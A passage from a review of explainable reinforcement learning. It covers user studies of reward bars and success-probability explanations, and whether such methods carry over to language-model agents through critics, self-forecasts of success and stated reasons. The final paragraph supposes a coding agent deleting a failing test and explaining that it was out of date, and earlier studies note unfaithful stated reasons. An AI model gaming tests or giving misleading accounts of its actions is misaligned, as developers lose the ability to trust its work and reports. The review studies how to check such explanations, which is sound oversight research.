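Participants did worst on questions about why the agent chose one action over another and how certain it was. Accuracy on these questions was 72%, and two of them took unusually long and had success rates of only 61% and 63%. This is a little disappointing, because reward decomposition is meant for comparing two actions.

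The study had no control group. Metzger and colleagues argue that one would have been unfair because engineers without the dashboard could realistically only have guessed. If that is true, a control group would have scored about 21%, which would have been worth showing. But an engineer who knows that servers cost money could perhaps work out some answers without any chart. For the journal version, Metzger and colleagues (2024) did include a control group, splitting 73 engineers into one group with the dashboard and one without.

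The 2023 participants were also mostly students and researchers, with 11% from industry. The dashboard combines several displays, so we can't tell from their scores how much the decomposed rewards contributed.

### Percentages that people like

Cruz and colleagues tested success-probability explanations by asking people how useful they were. They recruited 228 people on Mechanical Turk and dropped those who finished suspiciously fast, which left 183. Each participant saw a robot make eight moves in four settings: a small island, a set of rooms, a table of objects to sort, and a real room with a physical robot. After each move, the robot gave an explanation based on either a Q-value or a chance of success, with the type chosen at random. Participants rated the explanation from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

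| Self-rated expertise in machine learning | Q-value | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The paper's significance tests compare each explanation with the midpoint of the scale, not with the other explanation. This hardly matters for non-experts, because the gap of 5.6 points between the two explanations is far too large to be due to chance. The experts' gap of one point is less certain.

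The Q-value explanation was a weak comparison, though. It said that the robot had moved east because that action had a Q-value of −0.411, which would confuse almost anyone. The alternative said that moving east had a 65.6% probability of reaching the green position, so it used a familiar unit and also named the goal. People may have preferred it partly because it told them what the robot was trying to do. Comparing it with a sentence that named the goal but gave no number would have been a better test of whether the percentage itself helps.

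Non-experts rated percentages that compared the robot's action with another one slightly higher than percentages for the chosen action alone (7.88 against 7.25). Experts rated the comparisons lower (8.15 against 8.58). The non-experts' ratings fit Miller's finding that people want contrastive explanations, but the two kinds of explanation described different actions, so the actions could account for the difference.

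Participants never learned how often the robots succeeded, so an inaccurate percentage would not have lowered their ratings. Made-up percentages would probably have been rated just as highly. Some of the percentages participants saw came from the logarithmic formula, which can give a low probability of success to a route that is long but not risky.

### Liking, trusting and predicting

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on *subjective* measures like these ratings, which record opinions such as how satisfied or confident people feel. *Objective* measures record what people can do, such as predicting the agent's next action, identifying its goal, or working out what would have to change for it to act differently. When people work alongside agents, researchers can also measure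 how well the team performs and how often its members get in each other's way.

Liking an explanation, trusting an agent and being able to predict its actions are different things, and each can occur without the others. People may like an explanation because it is short and uses familiar words, whether or not it is true. Trust is only desirable when the agent is reliable. Suppose one delivery robot succeeds on 95% of its trips and another on 50%. An explanation that makes people trust both robots more makes them worse at deciding when to step in, even if they say it helped. Predictions can be checked against what the agent does, which makes them a more objective measure, but people can sometimes guess the next action without understanding anything about the agent.

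None of the studies above measured trust by observing whether people relied on an agent or overrode it, and Cruz and colleagues say they didn't evaluate trust. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) at least measured trust separately from prediction. Its 81 participants first answered prediction questions and then filled in a survey that included ratings of satisfaction and trust.

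In studies that measured both, people's ratings of explanations often didn't match their performance. In Towers and colleagues' study, people felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video (3.50 against 3.56), but they were nearly twice as accurate with the video. In Septon and colleagues' highway study, people gave better answers with reward bars but were no more confident or satisfied.

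Contrastive explanations may be another example. *ACTER* (2024) tested explanations that showed how a different sequence of earlier actions would have avoided a failure. These explanations didn't help non-experts diagnose or correct failures any better than explanations without such alternatives. This doesn't contradict the results of Cruz and colleagues, whose explanations compared two percentages instead. But a high rating for a contrastive explanation is weak evidence that the user could fix the robot.

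Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure *actionability*, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behavior. This definition is too broad on its own because a persuasive but false explanation can also change behavior. Khan and colleagues' course planner changed some students' minds, which counts as a change in behavior, but the change was an improvement only if the planner's courses were better. The proposed tests mostly avoid this problem because they compare people's answers with the facts.

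Gyevnar and Towers accept that ratings still matter, because people may refuse to use a tool they dislike. The low ratings for temporal rewards would be a practical problem even if the charts had worked better.

Most papers in the field report neither kind of measure. Towers and colleagues report that only 16 of the 74 papers in Milani and colleagues' survey (22%) included user studies. Saulières counted more papers and found a similar share, 23%.

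### For whom, and compared with what

These studies found the largest gains when they used the weakest comparisons. Engineers with a dashboard scored 55 percentage points higher than random answers would, and success probabilities shown as percentages scored more than 5 points out of 10 higher than unexplained Q-values. When people who saw reward bars were compared with people who watched the same agent without them, some of whom had saliency maps instead, the bars accounted for about 5% of the variation in description scores.

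Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that gets either no explanation or only a plain description of the agent's next action. Towers and colleagues' sentence about the next action is such a description. Temporal rewards outperformed it by 6 percentage points, which is a fairer measure of their value than their 10-point advantage over guessing.

There is good evidence that reward bars help people without AI training understand what an agent prioritizes, but the evidence that they help people predict what it will do next is poor. A plausible reason is that someone who knows an agent values speed above lane changes still has to work out which action will bring the most speed, which the agent may have learned from thousands of games. There is also good evidence that non-experts find success probabilities more useful than Q-values, but these studies provide no evidence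 that success probabilities help anyone predict or supervise a robot.

For developers, the most important open question is whether these explanations help with debugging. Juozapaitis and colleagues and MacGlashan and colleagues used component values to find real faults in their agents, but they were experts using their own tools. A better test would be to plant a fault in an agent, give reward bars to half of a group of developers, and count how many in each half find and fix it. None of the studies described here did this. The closest result is from Anderson and colleagues' study, in which only a few people noticed the agent's paranoia, all of whom had reward bars.

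### When the explanation is wrong

None of these studies deliberately gave some participants false reward bars or false percentages to see whether they would notice. Two did use misleading bars, but not to test their effect. Anderson and colleagues' bars included penalties for mistakes that the trained agent no longer made. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, so each bar assumed the agent would pursue one reward alone from then on. Neither study had a group with corrected bars, so nobody knows whether the errors changed people's answers.

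The closest thing to a direct test used explanations in words. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used language models to explain agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Some agents followed an unexpected strategy, such as exploring every room before clearing any rubble. The 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again.

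The researchers gave the language model either rules from a decision tree that imitated the agent or samples of the agent's past behavior. With samples, the model often attributed the obvious strategy to the agent by default. In a separate check of situations that fitted either strategy, 90% of its explanations from the tree identified the exploring agent's strategy correctly, while none of those from samples did.

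Explanations from the tree multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation, and by about 14 compared with explanations from samples. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.28, which suggests that people had much lower odds of predicting correctly with explanations from samples than with no explanation. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds. In interviews, some said they knew that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it at least as much as the other kind, because it could have been right for a different agent.

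Zhang and colleagues also report that people can't reliably detect false statements, since the passages that participants marked had no significant connection with the ones that were actually false. This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The estimated odds ratio was 1.62, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of

$$e^{0.482 \,\pm\, 1.96 \times 0.942} \approx 0.26 \text{ to } 10.3$$

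A value of 1 would mean participants couldn't tell true from false, and a value of 10 would mean they were rather good at it. The study was too small to distinguish between the two.

Researchers could easily run a similar test on reward bars by swapping the values of two components, such as speed and lane changes, for half of the participants, then asking everyone to describe the agent and predict its next moves. If the swap made no difference to the answers, people weren't using the bars. If it made their answers worse without lowering their confidence, the bars would be informative, but errors in them could mislead people without their noticing.

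## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model agent acts through this text, for example by writing a command for a computer to run and then reading the result. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, and the terms state, action and reward still apply. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token. In the simplest case, the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks whether the answer is right.

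Language-model agents usually lack the Q-values that reward decomposition splits into components, because many developers no longer train a value function for these models.

### Four attempts and no value function

An older actor-critic method, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), trains a critic alongside the language model. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), developers dropped it because the critic is as large as the language model and they considered its estimates too unreliable to justify training it.

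*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) compares attempts instead. The model tries the same task several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. With four attempts and a reward of 1 for success, the results are:

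| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. In the last row, no attempt beats the others, so the model learns nothing. This can happen often. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation. In their original setup, about 15 of every 16 groups of attempts gave no training signal because all the attempts in the group earned the same reward.

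An advantage exists only after the attempts have finished, so it isn't a prediction. It also depends on the group, and the same successful attempt scores 1.73 in one group and 0.58 in another. In the basic method, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the number can't show which command helped.

A developer can still estimate a chance of success from outside the model by restarting it many times from the same point and counting how often it succeeds. With 128 restarts and a true chance of 50%, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, or 6.3 for the difference between two actions. Restarting is easy partway through a proof but not after the agent has sent an email. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contains information about how well an attempt will turn out. A predictor can use this activity to estimate success with less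 compute, but it is still separate from the process that picks the next token.

### What can still be split

Some rewards for language models have several parts. A grader might score a research report on a rubric, with separate points for accuracy and citations. GRPO uses only the total, but its advantage splits exactly:

$$\hat{A}_i = \sum_c \frac{r_{i,c} - \mu_c}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the group's average score on item $c$, and $\sigma$ is still the standard deviation of the totals. Take four reports:

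| Report | Accuracy | Citations | Total | Advantage | From accuracy | From citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 | +1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Report B has the worst accuracy and the best citations, yet it gets the same training signal as report D, which is average. This is useful to a developer who wonders why a model isn't getting more accurate. But it explains only the training signal, not why the model wrote report B, because the model had no rubric scores when it was writing.

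The same formula works for a reward model with separate outputs for qualities such as accuracy and politeness, as long as the total reward is a weighted sum of those outputs. Other reward models score each step of an answer. These scores show where an attempt went wrong but not always how, because a step gets only one score even if it contains both a wrong premise and a badly written command.

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, divide the credit by skill. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, one attempt might fail to gather the right items while another gathers them but misreads the results. If both earn 0.4, GRPO treats them alike. Terzolo and colleagues have the model grade its own attempts from 1 to 5 on a fixed list of subtasks, then divide the reward $R_i$ according to the grades $g_{i,k}$:

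$$r_{i,k} = R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j}-1)}$$

Suppose the first attempt gets a 2 for gathering and a 4 for reasoning, and the second gets the reverse. The first attempt's 0.4 becomes 0.1 for gathering and 0.3 for reasoning, while the second's becomes 0.3 and 0.1. Each attempt is above average on one subtask and below average on the other. If the subtasks have equal weight, these differences cancel in the total. The method therefore also has the model identify the turn that decided each subtask, and concentrates the credit around that turn.

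The shares always add up to the real reward, so the model can't earn more by grading itself generously. But they measure skill poorly. If an attempt earns 1 and gets a 5 for both gathering and reasoning, gathering's share is 0.5. Lowering only the reasoning grade to 3 raises gathering's share to 0.67. An attempt that earns nothing gets a share of 0 for every subtask, whatever its grades.

The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 11.5 points in ScienceWorld and 9.8 in a game about crossing a frozen lake, but showed no clear gain on question answering or research reports. The method also lets the model retry failed attempts, so the gains don't come from the split alone. Like rubric scores, the shares show which parts of an attempt training reinforced, but the trained model doesn't use them when it acts.

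### What a critic knows about success

Some developers still train a critic. On tasks with a checkable answer, its values can be success probabilities, as the delivery robot's Q-values were. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of a half-written answer is then the chance that the model will finish it correctly. Adding a token to a text produces exactly one new text, so a critic can also compare two possible next tokens by valuing the two resulting texts. To compare two commands, someone would have to average the critic's values over the computer's possible replies to each.

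Li and colleagues tested a critic that had learned from about 560,000 checked attempts at math problems. They measured its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. During training, the critic's AUROC rose from 0.913 to 0.965 across all problems, and from 0.765 to 0.842 when they compared only attempts at the same problem.

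The gap between those figures matters for explanation because a person who asks why the model took one step instead of another is asking about attempts at the same problem. After reading just 256 tokens of an attempt, the critic had an AUROC of 0.958 across problems, largely because it could recognize hard problems. Among attempts at the same problem, it started near chance and reached 0.84 only after 4,096 tokens.

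Wang and colleagues tested how often an ordinary PPO critic's estimates moved in the right direction when the chance of success rose or fell over a stretch of an answer. They measured that chance by restarting a model 128 times from each of nine points in its answers. The critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one answer, the model wrongly concluded that "the only solution is x=0", which cut the measured chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's estimate rose by 4.

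Their own critic adds up changes in the log-odds of success, using the rule

$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the chance rises to 75%. Models trained with this critic did much better at math, but in a test with a fixed model, the critic got the direction of the change right only 52.7% of the time. Some of the true changes are probably too small to measure with 128 restarts, but keeping only the clearer ones raised the figure to just 53.9%.

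*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related problem. Its critic's value fell when the model ran into a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it. The paper attributes this to the critic predicting the final result rather than evaluating the current step. That can't be the whole reason, because a correct prediction of the final result should fall as soon as a mistake makes failure likely, as the measured chance of success did at "x=0".

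Like any critic paired with an actor, a language model's critic doesn't choose the tokens, and its output may not be a probability. Li and colleagues found that the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.46 to 1.08 across nine versions of their critic. When two answers to the same problem reached the same result, the critic scored the longer one lower. When the researchers used its raw score as the reward, the model stopped reasoning.

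### Asking the agent for a forecast

A language model can also state its chance of success in words. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One copy of a model did the work, and another forecast the first copy's chance of success. The table gives the average forecasts made at three points during the work and after a review of the finished code.

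| Model | Actual success | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The forecasts fell during the work, which brought most of them closer to the actual rates. But they fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so they didn't distinguish the two much better than before. AUROC stayed near 0.53 for GPT, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini and fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude. Forecasts made before any work began distinguished successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished code did, though the differences weren't significant.

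Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the forecasts. GPT's forecasts fell equally for good and bad code, so a simple recalibration would have worked better. Gemini's and Claude's fell more for bad code, which suggests that the search found some real problems, but the samples were too small to be sure.

Developers have since replaced these models, and a newer one, GLM-5.2, was less overconfident on different tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to forecast their success at command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 73% of attempts in one benchmark and 62% in a harder one, and overestimated these rates by 13 and 15 percentage points. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score of the three on the easier benchmark, 0.21 (lower is better), but always forecasting 73% would have scored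 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model state its chance of success at every step of household tasks in a text game. The model earned more reward the closer its forecasts were to the final outcomes. Training cut its expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, but did not clearly change how often it succeeded.

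Much of this improvement came from the model learning that it usually fails. Its average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. A constant forecast of 6% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained models scored 0.044 to 0.054. The model also got better at predicting, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It didn't get measurably better at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task, although a model trained on a second game improved at this during its first few steps.

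Cruz and colleagues' explanations provide separate forecasts for two possible actions, but none of these studies collected such forecasts from language models. The results so far give little reason to expect them to be accurate, because the models mostly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

### Reasons in the model's own words

Language models can also explain themselves in sentences, which no table of Q-values can do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether these explanations help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation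 delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, the gain is 6 of a possible 30 points, or 20%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that models' own explanations contain some information that an outsider couldn't work out from the answer.

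But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the principle, though plausible, can't have decided both cases.

These were single judgments, and the observers were language models, not people. Mendi and Bent studied a choice closer to an agent's, whether to speak or stay silent, using *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 from the conversation's text alone. The probe's AUROC stayed near 0.66 until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached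 0.98 at the end. The model apparently didn't decide first and invent the reasoning afterwards.

The reasons the model gave are harder to confirm. Mendi and Bent sorted them into five types, such as correcting a fact, and looked at cases where the stated type differed from the correct one. A probe for the model's internal reason matched the stated type in 26% of these cases before the reasoning and 40% afterwards. By then the model had written the reason down, so the probe may simply have picked up the written text. The categories were also unreliable, since two people who labeled the same 120 explanations agreed on only 38% of them.

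To test whether the reasoning affected the decision, the researchers cut it off halfway, which changed 28% of decisions. Replacing it with meaningless filler changed 40%. The words therefore mattered somewhat, but much of the effect came from disrupting the format. The first test alone would have overstated the reasoning's influence.

A robot's actions can improve without its reasoning improving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared a self-driving model's output on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model's planned path was often closer to an expert driver's, even in scenes where an annotator found that its written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

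They then trained a model to keep each stage of its reasoning consistent with the scene, the other stages and the final path. For example, if the reasoning includes a fallen tree blocking the lane and a clear lane next to it, the path should change lanes. The trained model responded better to edited scenes with rare hazards. Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, since the model could compute its path directly from the camera image and still generate reasons that match.

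### What each explanation could get wrong

| Explanation | Possible error | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Component values | The size of a part, or whether the parts affect the choice | Compare them with the rewards that follow, and change a weight |
| A critic's chance of success | Whether a particular step helped | Restart from before and after the step, and count successes |
| The agent's own forecast | How often it succeeds, and whether this attempt is going well | Count successes, and compare attempts at the same task |
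| A stated reason | What decided the action | Change the thing the reason mentions, and see whether the action changes |

A stated reason has two advantages over a list of values. The model can mention something no designer thought of, such as a misleading comment in a file. And if the model writes the reason before acting, the reason becomes part of its input and can influence the action, which a discarded critic can't do.

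An agent's stated reason is harder to check than a forecast because there is no single correct value to compare it with. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and explains that the test was out of date. If the agent had forecast an 80% chance of completing the whole task, a developer could easily check that by running it a hundred times. To check the reason, the developer would have to update the test, confirm that it still fails, and run the agent again. If the agent deleted the test in 18 of 20 runs before the update and 17 of 20 after, the test being out of date probably had little effect on the agent's decision.
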